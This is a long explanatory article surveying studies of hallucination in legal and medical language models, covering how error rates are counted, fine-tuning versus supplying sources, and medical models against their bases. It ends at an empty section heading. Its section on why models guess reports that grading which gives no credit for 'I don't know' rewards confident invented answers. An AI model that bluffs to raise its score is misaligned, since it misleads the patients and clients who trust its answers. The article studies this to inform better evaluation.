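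Das and colleagues also sorted the original questions by who might ask them, and concluded that legal experts' questions generally led to fewer hallucinations than those of officials or ordinary citizens. Their figures support this only for some systems. On the civil code with keyword search, Llama hallucinated in 26.2% of answers to experts' questions and 80.0% of answers to citizens' questions. GPT-5's rates were 11.7% for experts' questions and 2.9% for citizens' questions. Citizens' questions in this set are mostly about a single fact, such as an age limit, which a strong model can usually take from the right passage.

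### Types of error in contracts

An overall rate also doesn't show what the errors are about. In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) gave four general models 510 commercial contracts and asked them to find 41 types of clause in each, or report that a clause was absent. Experts had already marked the right answers, and a separate judge model compared the clauses the models found with the experts' versions.

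The four models had similar error rates overall, getting the content wrong in 50.9% to 56.5% of the clauses they had correctly located, but the rates varied widely by subject. Every model got the content wrong in about two-thirds or more of the clauses on amounts and on obligations, but in only 29% to 35% of those on dates and periods. A date is usually a single value to copy, while an obligation has conditions and exceptions that the model must preserve. The results for amounts are more worrying, because the instructions had warned the models about common mistakes. Yadav and Gurugubelli suspect that the models were defaulting to typical figures from their training, such as a liability cap of $5 million.

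Two models with nearly identical totals also erred in opposite directions. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a clause wrong, it added a condition that wasn't in the contract in 21.0% of cases, whereas Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, dropped a real condition in 23.7%. Yadav and Gurugubelli subtract the share of dropped conditions from the share of added ones, which gives +0.16 for GPT-5.2 and −0.20 for Qwen. They consider additions safer when a missed obligation would be costly, since a reviewer can see an addition and reject it. That assumes the reviewer compares the clause with the contract, and a client who instead trusts an invented liability cap could lose a lot of money.

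These rates are high partly because the judge was very strict. It marked a clause wrong for leaving out one exception, so many of these "hallucinations" would count as omissions under Magesh and colleagues' test. The labels also all come from one AI judge, and the researchers did not check them against human labels. AI judges can be fairly reliable. In *Do No Harm?* (2026), a study of medical chatbots on the web, the judge had a different task, and human reviewers who checked its scores for 300 chatbots agreed in 90.5% to 94.0% of cases.

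### Why rates from different studies cannot be compared

In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) had a language model write clinical notes for 100 conversations between doctors and patients. An AI judge told to flag anything not explicitly said in the conversation found a mean hallucination rate of 35.2%. The researchers then let the judge accept medical synonyms and reasonable inferences, and gave it reference works on medical terms. The rate for the same notes fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found.

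Much of the difference came from normal medical writing. If a patient describes burning stomach pain after months of taking ibuprofen, a doctor would write "peptic ulcer" in the note as a likely diagnosis, even if the patient never heard those words. The literal judge counted such diagnoses as invented. The second judge's average is more believable, although it can match the human average even if the judge and the humans objected to different statements. The researchers work for Augnito, a company with a product interest in clinical notes, so another group should repeat the test.

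The unit of counting can change a rate even more. On the GDPR questions, GPT-5 with keyword search made about 18 claims per answer. Only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one unsupported claim. These figures are consistent, since if each of 18 claims had an independent 1.5% chance of being unsupported, about 24% of answers would contain at least one. Das and colleagues also report a stricter count, limited to claims that the evidence contradicts, which gives 10.7% of answers. The strict figures need caution, because several of those for the civil code are higher than the ordinary rates, which would be impossible if both counted the same claims.

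Studies also divide by different totals. Yadav and Gurugubelli's 51.8% for GPT-5.2 counts only clauses that were in the contracts. If clauses that the model made up are included, the rate is 62.4%. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) has 6,000 questions in six fields, including health and law, according to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), and its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets 8 wrong and declines to answer 2, its rate on this measure is 8 out of 10, or 80%, although it hallucinated on only 8% of all the questions.

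Some studies count every false statement, while others count only the serious ones. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test on chest X-rays, keyword software found hallucinations in 61.9% of the outputs of one model, BiomedCLIP, while an AI judge found errors with direct clinical impact in 36.4%. Reading an X-ray is also a different task from answering a written question, and harder questions raise the rate however hallucinations are counted. So if one study reports 20% for a specialised model and another reports 35% for a general one, the gap may not reflect any difference between the models. The comparison is informative only if both models answered the same questions and the same graders applied the same definition.

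### Why models guess

If a model hasn't learned a dose, answering "I don't know" would not be a hallucination under any of the narrower definitions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical explanation of why models so often guess instead, based on the first stage of training and on how developers grade the resulting model.

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns which text is probable. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so the model can get them right in new sentences. Some facts, such as a person's birthday, can't be worked out from other examples, but a model that has learned what birthdays look like will still produce a plausible date. When Kalai and colleagues asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

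They make this precise by comparing two tasks, producing true statements and sorting true statements from false ones. If $V$ is the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible false ones, then

$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the error rate when one sorts statements into true and false by treating those above a certain probability as true. The fraction is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with the 364 false birthdays for each true one. The last term, $\delta$, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and pre-training tends to make it small. So where a model's probabilities don't separate true statements from false ones, it must often produce falsehoods, even if its training text contained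 no errors.

As a rule of thumb for facts without a pattern, the hallucination rate after pre-training should be at least about the share of training facts that appear only once. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The author of a minor court opinion is the same sort of fact, whereas the six-year limit for contract claims appears in many documents. Dahl and colleagues found that models do better on prominent cases, which fits this account, though prominent cases may be easier for other reasons too.

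The rule applies to a model that has only been pre-trained. Later training can teach it to decline to answer, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. They often don't, and the second part of the explanation is that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". For example, two models might both have learned the answers to 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions. On the other 40, one answers "I don't know", while the other guesses among four options and gets 10 right.

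| Scoring rule | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost nothing | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong answers cost 1 point | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong answers cost 3 points | 60 | −20 |

Under the first rule, the model that gave 30 false answers scores best. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $L$ points and abstaining earns 0, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - L(1-p)$ on average. Guessing is therefore better than abstaining only if $p$ is above $L/(1+L)$. With no penalty, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile, but with a penalty of 3 the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

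The usual MedQA score gives no credit for admitting ignorance, and neither do most of the well-known general tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten of these general tests in 2025 and found that nine gave no such credit. The tenth used a rubric, but an honest "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, so they may choose the version that is better at guessing.

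The later journal article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), demonstrates this incentive with an experiment. The researchers had four leading models answer factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This precaution reduced every model's errors but also its accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question and applied it, the precaution improved the scores. Even when the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, which is worse than they would have scored by answering "I don't know" every time.

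The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish how much of today's hallucination is due to grading. The experiment tested which method would score higher, but did not train models under different scoring rules and compare the results. The theory also doesn't determine what the penalty for a mistake should be. Kalai and colleagues accept that how serious a mistake is depends on the situation, so they want each test to state its own penalty. A penalty that suits a trivia quiz would be far too low for a question about drug doses in pregnancy, while a very high one would favour a model that hardly ever answers.

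## Whether fine-tuning teaches facts, and how it compares with supplying sources

A model that hasn't learned a drug's dose tends to guess one. A developer can try to teach it the dose by fine-tuning, or can leave the weights unchanged and put a document that gives the dose in the prompt. The choice depends on how fine-tuning affects the model's knowledge. Test scores alone don't show this, because a score can rise for at least three reasons.

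Suppose people ask a model how long a supplier in Scotland has to sue over an unpaid invoice. The right answer is normally five years. If the base model never gives five years, however they word the question, and the fine-tuned model does, training has added a fact. If the base model gives five years on some attempts and six on others, and the fine-tuned model gives five every time, training has made a stored fact easier to recall. If the base model always gives five years, but in a rambling answer that the marking software can't read, training may have changed only how the model answers.

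A developer who wants to add facts to a model needs training texts that contain them, and has to check whether the model has learned them. Helping a model recall what it already knows, or improving how it answers, can take far less material, as with Med-PaLM, which used 65 examples.

### An experiment with known and unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) distinguished learning new facts from better recall of facts the model already knew. They used a mid-sized version of Google's PaLM 2 and short questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They gave the model no source documents.

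They began by finding out what the model knew before any fine-tuning. For each question they wrote ten prompts with different solved examples. From each prompt they took the model's most probable answer and 16 more answers sampled with some randomness, which made 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions | Example |
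|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most probable answer is right with every prompt | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | The most probable answer is right with some prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | The most probable answer is never right, but some sampled answers are | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | All 170 answers are wrong | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

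Next, they built training sets of equal size with different shares of facts the model didn't know, and fine-tuned the model on each for up to 50 passes. By the end, it could reproduce every training answer. The test questions were not in the training sets, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pre-training.

The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Its test score usually peaked after five to ten passes through the training set, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, deleting the unknown examples made almost no difference to the score. Accuracy then fell as the model learned them. When half the training examples were unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes. When all of them were unknown, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. Even on test questions that had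 been highly known before training, the accuracy of the model trained only on unknown facts dropped from 95.6% to 55.8%.

Gekhman and colleagues found that a simple formula described the pattern well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the number of known examples the model has learned so far, divided by the size of the training set, and $u$ is the same fraction for unknown examples. Learning the unknown half of a training set therefore lowers accuracy by about 4 points, which matches the fall from 43.0% to 38.8%. A similar formula with smaller effects held for types of question that were absent from the training set. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founder of a company. The researchers infer that the model was learning a general habit of giving answers without a basis. The results fit that explanation,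 but the researchers measured accuracy and did not observe the habit directly.

The experiment also gave good evidence that fine-tuning improves recall. Training only on maybe-known facts gave the best overall score, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for training only on highly known ones. Most of the difference came from test questions in the maybe-known category, where the scores were 69.9% and 60.1%. Neither training set contained the answers to those questions, so training can't have supplied them.

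### Remedies and later research

Developers can avoid most of the damage by stopping training when performance peaks, although this is harder when one training run covers many tasks that peak at different times. They can also remove examples that contain facts the model doesn't already know, but in medicine these may be the facts the training was supposed to add.

A third possibility is to keep the unknown questions but change their answers to "I don't know". When Gekhman and colleagues did this with the half-unknown training set, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Further training no longer reduced its accuracy on the questions it answered. Out of every 100 test questions, right answers fell from 43 to about 36 and wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22, which is probably a good exchange for questions about drug doses.

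The study tested one model, now old, on questions with answers a few words long. Related experiments had similar results, and the researchers report that Meta took this into account when it fine-tuned Llama 3, by matching the examples to what the model had learned in pre-training. *Gradual Learning* (2024) builds on the finding about maybe-known facts and organises fine-tuning around knowledge that the model has partly mastered. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites other research from that year on a possible mechanism, in which the name in a newly learned answer becomes more probable even in unrelated contexts. If so, a model newly taught that a certain drug treats one disease might start to name that drug for other diseases.

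All of this concerns supervised fine-tuning. Continued pre-training, in which the same fact often appears in many wordings, may be a better way to add facts. Chen and colleagues, who trained Thomson, tried it cautiously, with low learning rates, short runs or LoRA. After the later stages of training, none of these models did better than one that had skipped continued pre-training. Much more aggressive continued pre-training did help, once they had blended the new weights with the old ones to restore lost abilities. This suggests that a model has to change a lot to gain from a body of legal text, but the researchers measured overall scores, which don't show whether the model learned particular facts.

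They also found that the model had to learn when and how to use the text, as well as absorb it. So they generated practice questions from the company's documents and included in each question every fact and legal authority needed to answer it. Whether or not they intended it, this avoids rewarding a model for stating facts it never learned, which caused the damage in the PaLM 2 experiment.

### New names and familiar terms

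A fine-tuned model can do well on questions similar to its training questions without having learned the facts. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on questions and answers about a software library called Lamini. The library was new enough that it was probably not in the model's pre-training data. The fine-tuned model answered about 82% of the test questions correctly, but these closely resembled the training questions.

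The researchers then tested 39 names of functions and settings from the library. The purpose of 23 of them was easy to guess from the name, as with "cancel_job", while the other 16 had less helpful names, such as "test_cache". Only names that passed one stage went on to the next:

| Stage | Names with a guessable purpose | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what it does | 20 of 23 | 3 of 16 |
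| Name it from a description | 9 of 20 | 0 of 3 |
| Pick it out from similar names | 1 of 9 | none left |

The model seems to have worked out most of the functions' purposes from their names and learned little about the functions themselves. Similarly, a model can infer from the ending "-olol" that an unfamiliar drug is a beta blocker, a type of heart medicine, without having learned its dose or dangers.

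The study reports 0% retrieval for the names in the right-hand column, but that figure is based on only three names, since the other 13 had already failed. The training was also light, with only four passes through a small set of examples and LoRA adapters that held about 1% of the model's parameters. At that stage, the model in the PaLM 2 experiment had also learned few of its unknown facts. The result is a reason to distrust test questions that resemble the training data, but it is weak evidence about what a large medical training run could teach.

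Medical terms are a different case because most of them already appear in a general model's training data. Keng and Sun's *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* compared the medical model UltraMedical with the general Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two tasks, and UltraMedical scored lower on both. When choosing the right definition of a term in a patient's notes from five options, UltraMedical scored 74.1% and the general model 76.1%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. When deciding whether a term was specialist jargon in its context, where guessing gives 50%, UltraMedical scored 53.1% and the general model 58.8%.

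UltraMedical was wrong and the general model right on 368 items in the jargon task. In 367 of them, UltraMedical labelled an ordinary word, such as "tablet" in a list of medicines, as jargon. It was also more overconfident than the general model. The answers it gave a high probability were right less often than that probability implied.

Keng and Sun then looked for the cause inside the models. A model's output is a sum of contributions from many parts of the network, so they could measure how accurate each part would be if it alone determined the answer. The parts' accuracy rankings were similar in the two models, with correlations of 0.72 for definitions and 0.59 for jargon, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Medical training had apparently left the knowledge in the same parts and changed how much some of them contributed to the answer.

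To test this, Keng and Sun changed only how much each part of each model contributed. UltraMedical's score on the jargon task rose from 53.1% to 56.1%, while the general model's fell by a point. UltraMedical therefore already contained the information needed for some questions it had been getting wrong. The method misses indirect effects, where one part changes what a later part does. Keng and Sun also can't rule out that UltraMedical's training data or method caused its loss of accuracy, and their attempt to train a cleaner comparison model failed. Still, a medical model can evidently lose accuracy on medical language without losing much knowledge.

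### Knowledge in the weights and sources in the prompt

Retrieval avoids the difficulty of training facts into a model's weights, but the model still has to use the retrieved text. Three studies from 2026 tested specialised models and their general counterparts with and without sources, and the results seem to conflict.

Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma, each with 4 billion weights. Both answered the 1,273 test questions of MedQA, the licensing-exam set. In half the runs, software supplied the models with up to three passages from the explanations that accompany a different set of medical exam questions. *MedMeta*, the benchmark of meta-analysis conclusions, tested the versions with 27 billion weights. The models wrote conclusions for 81 meta-analyses,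 either from the title alone or with the abstracts of all the original studies, and AI judges scored the conclusions from 0 to 5.

| | General model, no sources | Medical model, no sources | General model, with sources | Medical model, with sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions right (Buskila) | 46.4% | 53.3% | 47.3% | 51.4% |
| Score for conclusions (*MedMeta*) | 1.77 | 2.17 | 2.58 | 2.72 |

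On the exam, medical training added 6.8 points, a gain far too large to be chance. MedGemma got 231 questions right that Gemma missed, but missed 144 that Gemma got right. Neither model gained significantly from retrieval, and MedGemma's score fell slightly. Gemma did use the passages, but they changed 156 of its answers from wrong to right and 145 from right to wrong, so they hurt almost as often as they helped.

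Buskila concludes that for small models, medical knowledge in the weights helps more than medical knowledge in the prompt. The role of knowledge in the weights is less certain than this suggests, because the test doesn't show whether MedGemma had more medical knowledge or was only better at answering exam questions.

In *MedMeta*, by contrast, Gemma with the abstracts easily outscored MedGemma without them. MedGemma led Gemma by 0.40 when neither had the abstracts and by 0.14 when both did. The 0.14 lead narrowly missed statistical significance, and the study didn't test whether the lead had shrunk by more than chance would explain. Human annotators, who scored 20 of the meta-analyses, found no significant difference between the models with or without the abstracts. The abstracts clearly helped both models, but it is less clear that they made medical training redundant.

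Supplied sources can also mislead a model. When the researchers reversed the factual claims in every abstract, all seven models wrote false conclusions and scored worse than when given only the title. MedGemma scored 1.00 and Gemma 0.98, so MedGemma's medical training did not protect it. The test was severe, since no correct abstract remained to contradict the false ones. But a groundedness check would have passed these conclusions, because the sources in the prompt supported them.

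The third study tested whether fine-tuning makes a model better at using sources. In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six small models on questions about Bangladeshi law in Bangla and English. Each training example included the section of law needed to answer it. The main test used 150 new multiple-choice questions, and two legally trained reviewers later confirmed the answer key. Each model answered the questions without any legal text and then with five sections from the relevant act, one of which governed the question. Each question was asked with its options in four different orders, and a model got credit only if it chose the right option every time.

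| Model | Original, no law | Original, with law | Fine-tuned, no law | Fine-tuned, with law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.7% | 27.3% | 44.9% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 38.7% | 57.3% | 52.0% | 71.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.7% | 68.0% | 53.8% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 57.3% | 76.7% | 60.0% | 78.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 70.0% | 84.7% | 58.9% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.7% | 94.0% | 69.1% | 91.1% |

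Supplying the law to the original model worked better than fine-tuning without it for every model except Llama-3.2-1B. Fine-tuning helped the two weakest models most and made the two strongest worse.

To find out whether fine-tuning had increased the models' use of the law, Mahadi and colleagues compared how much the law helped before and after:

$$(F_{\text{law}} - F_{\text{none}}) - (B_{\text{law}} - B_{\text{none}})$$

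where $F$ is the fine-tuned model's accuracy and $B$ the original model's. For Qwen3.5-4B this gives 22.0 − 17.3, or 4.7 points. That looks like greater use of the law, but the fine-tuned model was worse than the original in both conditions and had merely lost more without the law than with it. Across the six models the result ranged from −1.8 to 5.1 points, and none of the values differed significantly from zero.

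On real bar exam questions, the three weakest models seemed to benefit more from retrieved law after fine-tuning. That evidence is weaker, because the exam's answer key doesn't identify the governing section, so nobody can tell whether the search found it. The training was also easier than the test, because each training prompt contained one relevant section, while the test gave the models five to choose from. Training on five might have taught the models to pick out the right one.

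In the same study, a change in answer format looked like a gain in knowledge. Fine-tuning taught the models to end with a line giving the letter of their answer. When the scoring software accepted only that exact line, fine-tuning raised Qwen3.5-2B's score on the bar exam questions from 4.0% to 54.0%. The researchers then ignored the written answers and scored whichever of the four letters the model gave the highest probability. By this measure, the original model scored 51.0% and the fine-tuned model scored 54.0%. Formatting therefore accounted for 47 of the 50 points of apparent gain.

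### Why the results differ

How much a model gains from retrieval probably depends on its generation as well as its size. Buskila suggests that one possible reason retrieval failed on the medical exam is that a small model may struggle to read three passages and solve a problem at the same time. But Qwen3.5-0.8B, a fifth of the size of the models in that test, gained almost 19 points from the Bangladeshi statutes, while the slightly larger Llama-3.2-1B gained nothing.

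The content of the sources is a better explanation. In the other two studies, the prompt always contained the relevant material, whereas the exam explanations covered medicine broadly and might not have addressed the question. The search doesn't have to be perfect, however. On the Bangladeshi bar exam, where software had to find the law, retrieval raised the original Qwen3.5-4B's score on the English questions from 28.1% to 50.8%. The collection consisted of the acts on the exam syllabus, so it normally contained the governing rule.

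How much a source helps also depends on the task. A statute often settles a legal question, and the conclusion of a meta-analysis follows from the studies it pools. Many medical exam questions describe a patient, and the candidate must combine several findings into a diagnosis that no single passage may contain. The pregnant patient with the urinary infection is an easier case, because a passage that names the usual drugs in pregnancy nearly answers the question. Repeating Buskila's experiment with passages that doctors had chosen for each question could test these explanations. If the small models still didn't improve, the difficulty would lie in their reasoning.

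Fine-tuning may also compensate for poor search. *MedMeta* included a version in which software searched for the right abstracts among 25,000. When each search returned five documents, MedGemma led Gemma by 0.31, close to its lead without any sources. When each search returned ten, the lead was 0.15. The study didn't test these gaps for significance, but they fit the idea that knowledge in the weights is most useful when the sources are inadequate.

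### Thomson Reuters' retrieval tests

Tests with small models and multiple-choice questions are very different from a law firm's research. Thomson Reuters has tested Thomson on harder work, in which the model searches for sources by itself and writes a report with citations.

*Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* (Hron and Schwarz, 2026) describes a test with 53 research questions written by Thomson Reuters's legal experts. The company's model, Thomson, searched its legal databases, Westlaw and Practical Law, while general models from other companies searched the open web. AI judges rated Thomson higher on both completeness and factuality, the company's term for groundedness, but the unequal sources could explain that. Bob Ambrogi, who runs LawNext, wrote that any strong model with Westlaw should beat one that has only the web.

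When Ambrogi asked what would happen if all the models had equal access, Thomson Reuters' chief technology officer, Joel Hron, gave results from a test in which they all searched the company's content with the same simple software. The four models' overall scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.91, and Thomson scored 0.89, so at least one general model did better than Thomson on the company's own sources. Hron took the result as further evidence of the content's value, but the test can't measure that because every model had the content. It does separate the effect of the model from that of the sources, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

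That requires Thomson's own base model, Qwen3.5-397B. In the legal research results reported by Chen and colleagues, where every model had the same tools, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.8 out of 100, Thomson 88.9 and the base model 87.3. The first two scores agree with Hron's figures. Fine-tuning therefore added 1.6 points, which could easily be chance with 53 questions. The gain was 3.7 points on 48 tax questions, and a smaller version of Thomson gained 3.0 points over its own base model on the legal questions. The overall score may understate the differences, since a fifth of it depends on relevance, where nearly all models do well.

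LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) describes an in-house test that compared models with Thomson Reuters' content and with only the web, which shows which model gains most from the content. Thomson beat GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 when all had the content, but it did not lead with only the web. Andrew Bean, who leads the company's evaluations, was more modest to SiliconANGLE, describing Thomson's performance with the content as roughly equal or slightly better.

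This is the reverse of the pattern in *MedMeta*, where the specialised model's lead was largest without sources. If Thomson's main advantage were legal facts stored in its weights, it would probably show on the web too. Bean's explanation is that Thomson was trained to use the company's tools, in which case the gain would mostly reflect skill in searching and citing. That is compatible with the Bangladeshi results, because those models were never trained to search. It would also give some support to Thomson Reuters' claim that training achieves something that access to content alone does not. But Qwen3.5-397B may already have been better at using a legal database than GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 before Thomson Reuters trained it. Running the base model under the same two conditions would show how much of Thomson's extra gain came from the training.

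## Accuracy of fine-tuned medical models against their base models

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base is easier in medicine than in law, because many developers of medical models publish the weights and start from base models whose weights are also public. Yet developers have often compared their models with something other than the base. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. The developers of Clinical-Camel, a medical model with 70 billion weights, compared it with GPT-4, which differs in design and size. The developers of Meditron fine-tuned it on the training questions of a medical exam set, then compared it with Clinical-Camel, which they only prompted. Any advantage for Meditron could come from the medical articles in its training or just from practice on that exam.

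### Pairing each model with its base

Jeong and colleagues paired ten medical models with their bases, which ranged from 7 to 70 billion weights. Most of the medical models had received continued pre-training on research articles from the PubMed database. The tests included 13 sets of mostly exam-style questions and eight tasks based on clinical notes, such as working out what an abbreviation means or whether a patient has diabetes. For each model and test, the procedure was:

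1. Try up to 11 prompt layouts with ten different sets of three solved examples, which makes 110 combinations, and keep the one that scores best on a separate set of questions. Do this for the medical model and its base independently.
2. Give both models the same test questions, each with its own best prompt.
3. Draw 10,000 random resamples of the test questions and calculate the difference in accuracy in each. The medical model wins only if the middle 95% of these differences lies above zero. If that range includes zero, the result is a tie.

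The researchers also repeated the tests without solved examples, and again after fine-tuning both models in each pair on the test's own training questions.

| Test | Medical model wins | Ties | Medical model loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, no examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Exam questions, three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, no examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
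| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Exam questions, after fine-tuning both | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes, after fine-tuning both | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

People often quote figures from an earlier version of the study, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024), which tested seven medical models on exam questions only and reported a 12.1% win rate with three examples. The later version's 12.4% comes from the same seven models, but it pools all 89 pairings of a model with a test, while the earlier version averaged the models' win rates. The 26.7% in the later version's abstract is for clinical notes, so it doesn't mean that medical models had improved.

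Many of the losses on exam questions probably came from answers in the wrong format. When the models could answer only with an option letter, losses without examples in the prompt fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, and wins rose to 16.9%. Some of the wins had a similar cause. Clinical-Camel beat its base, Llama 2 70B, on seven of the eight clinical-note tasks when neither model had examples. Three of the tasks had notes short enough to leave room for examples, and Clinical-Camel won none of those when examples were included. Llama 2 70B had not been trained to follow instructions, so without examples to follow, it may often have failed to give a usable answer.

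The last two rows are relevant to a hospital that plans to fine-tune a model for one task anyway. Starting from a medical model raised scores on exam questions by only 1.6 percentage points on average and made almost no difference on clinical notes. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) reports similar results for newer models identifying clinical terms in Japanese text. Without fine-tuning for the task, Google's MedGemma scored 0.018 higher than Gemma on a scale from 0 to 1, and the medical model Med42 scored 0.137 lower than a general Llama model. After the same fine-tuning, MedGemma scored 0.908 and Gemma 0.907, while Med42 scored 0.911 and Llama 0.914.

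### How a gain shrinks when the base model gets its own prompt

Suppose a developer tests a new medical model on 265 questions, the size of one of the exam sets, and finds the prompt that suits it best. With that prompt the medical model gets 186 right and its base gets 159. The developer then searches for the base model's own best prompt, and the base gets 180. These numbers are invented, but they show how the calculation works. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the medical model gets right, $c$ the number that only the base gets right, and $n$ the total. The difference in accuracy and its approximate 95% interval are

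$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{(b+c)-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

| Prompts | $b$ | $c$ | Difference | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models use the medical model's best prompt | 45 | 18 | 10.2 points | 4.4 to 15.9 | Win |
| Each model uses its own best prompt | 31 | 25 | 2.3 points | −3.3 to 7.8 | Tie |

The medical model gave the same answers both times. Most of its 10-point lead came from a prompt that didn't suit its rival.

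Jeong and colleagues found a larger reversal with Clinical-Camel. When both models used Clinical-Camel's best prompts with three examples, it beat its base model, Llama 2 70B, on six of 11 exam sets and lost on none. When Llama 2 70B had its own best prompts, Clinical-Camel won on none and lost on four. On one set, the two models' best prompts had the same instructions and question and, apart from the solved examples, differed mainly in punctuation. One put the word "Question" between asterisks with an equals sign after it, and the other put hash marks before the word and a colon after it.

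Ignoring chance exaggerates the gains further because any lead, however small, counts as a win. With prompts chosen only for the medical models and no statistical test, their win rate on exam questions with no examples in the prompt would have been 74.2% instead of 9.0%. A developer could get the higher figure without meaning to mislead, by spending weeks on the prompts for a new model and then using the same prompts on the old one for consistency.

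The study used only questions with fixed answers, so it can't show whether medical training improves the long answers that patients receive, which is where Med-PaLM improved most. The models are also old; the newest bases were from the Llama 3 family, released in 2024. PubMed was the main source of training text for nearly all the medical models, and general models had probably already learned from much of the same text.

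### Clinical tasks that the models had probably not practised

Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, expected medical models to outperform general ones on material outside their training data. They chose recent or little-used tests, including 140 diagnostic cases from the medical journal JAMA and 347 from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). They also included longer tasks, such as assigning the standard codes for diagnoses and procedures to a hospital discharge summary. The clearest results come from comparing two sizes of the medical model OpenBioLLM with the chat versions of Llama 3.

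| Test | Llama 3 8B | OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama 3 70B | OpenBioLLM-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA cases | 57.1% | 17.9% | 65.0% | 66.4% |
| NEJM cases | 64.3% | 30.0% | 74.6% | 74.1% |
| Noticing that a patient's record lacks the answer | 56.3% | 1.6% | 91.7% | 62.9% |
| Codes that really exist | 61.9% | 51.2% | 93.9% | 73.7% |

The 70-billion-parameter models did equally well on the journal cases, while the small medical model did far worse than its general counterpart. Medical training apparently made both sizes more likely to invent things. In the third test, the models answered questions about long, fictional patient records that sometimes didn't contain the answer, and OpenBioLLM-8B almost never noticed when it was missing. About a quarter of the codes that OpenBioLLM-70B produced don't exist, compared with 6% of Llama's. The journal version, *Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical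 fine-tuning for large language models* (2025), lists the medical models' greater tendency to hallucinate among its main findings. One exception was JSL-MedMNX, a 7-billion-parameter medical model, which noticed missing answers 52.3% of the time, compared with 42.5% for the general Mistral model.

Some of these comparisons do not pair the fine-tuned model with its actual base. According to Jeong and colleagues, OpenBioLLM-8B was built on plain Llama 3 8B, which had not been trained to chat. When compared with that base, with three examples in the prompt, OpenBioLLM-8B tied on 61.5% of exam sets and lost on 30.8%, a much milder result than the one above.

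The choice of base model to compare against matters even more for another medical model, BioMistral-7B. It was built on the first version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model. Jeong and colleagues compared it with that version and found that it won on 46.2% of exam sets and lost on none. Dorfner and colleagues compared it with the second version and found it 24 points behind on the JAMA cases.

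The OpenBioLLM-70B comparison used the right base model, so the medical model's worse performance on missing answers and invented codes is the best evidence here that medical training can increase hallucination. But it covers only one model, whose training data is undisclosed, and the researchers did not look for the best prompt for each model. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) later compared answers to patients and found that medical models in three pairs were about as risky in total as their general counterparts, though the kinds of risk differed.

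### Newer results in favour of medical training

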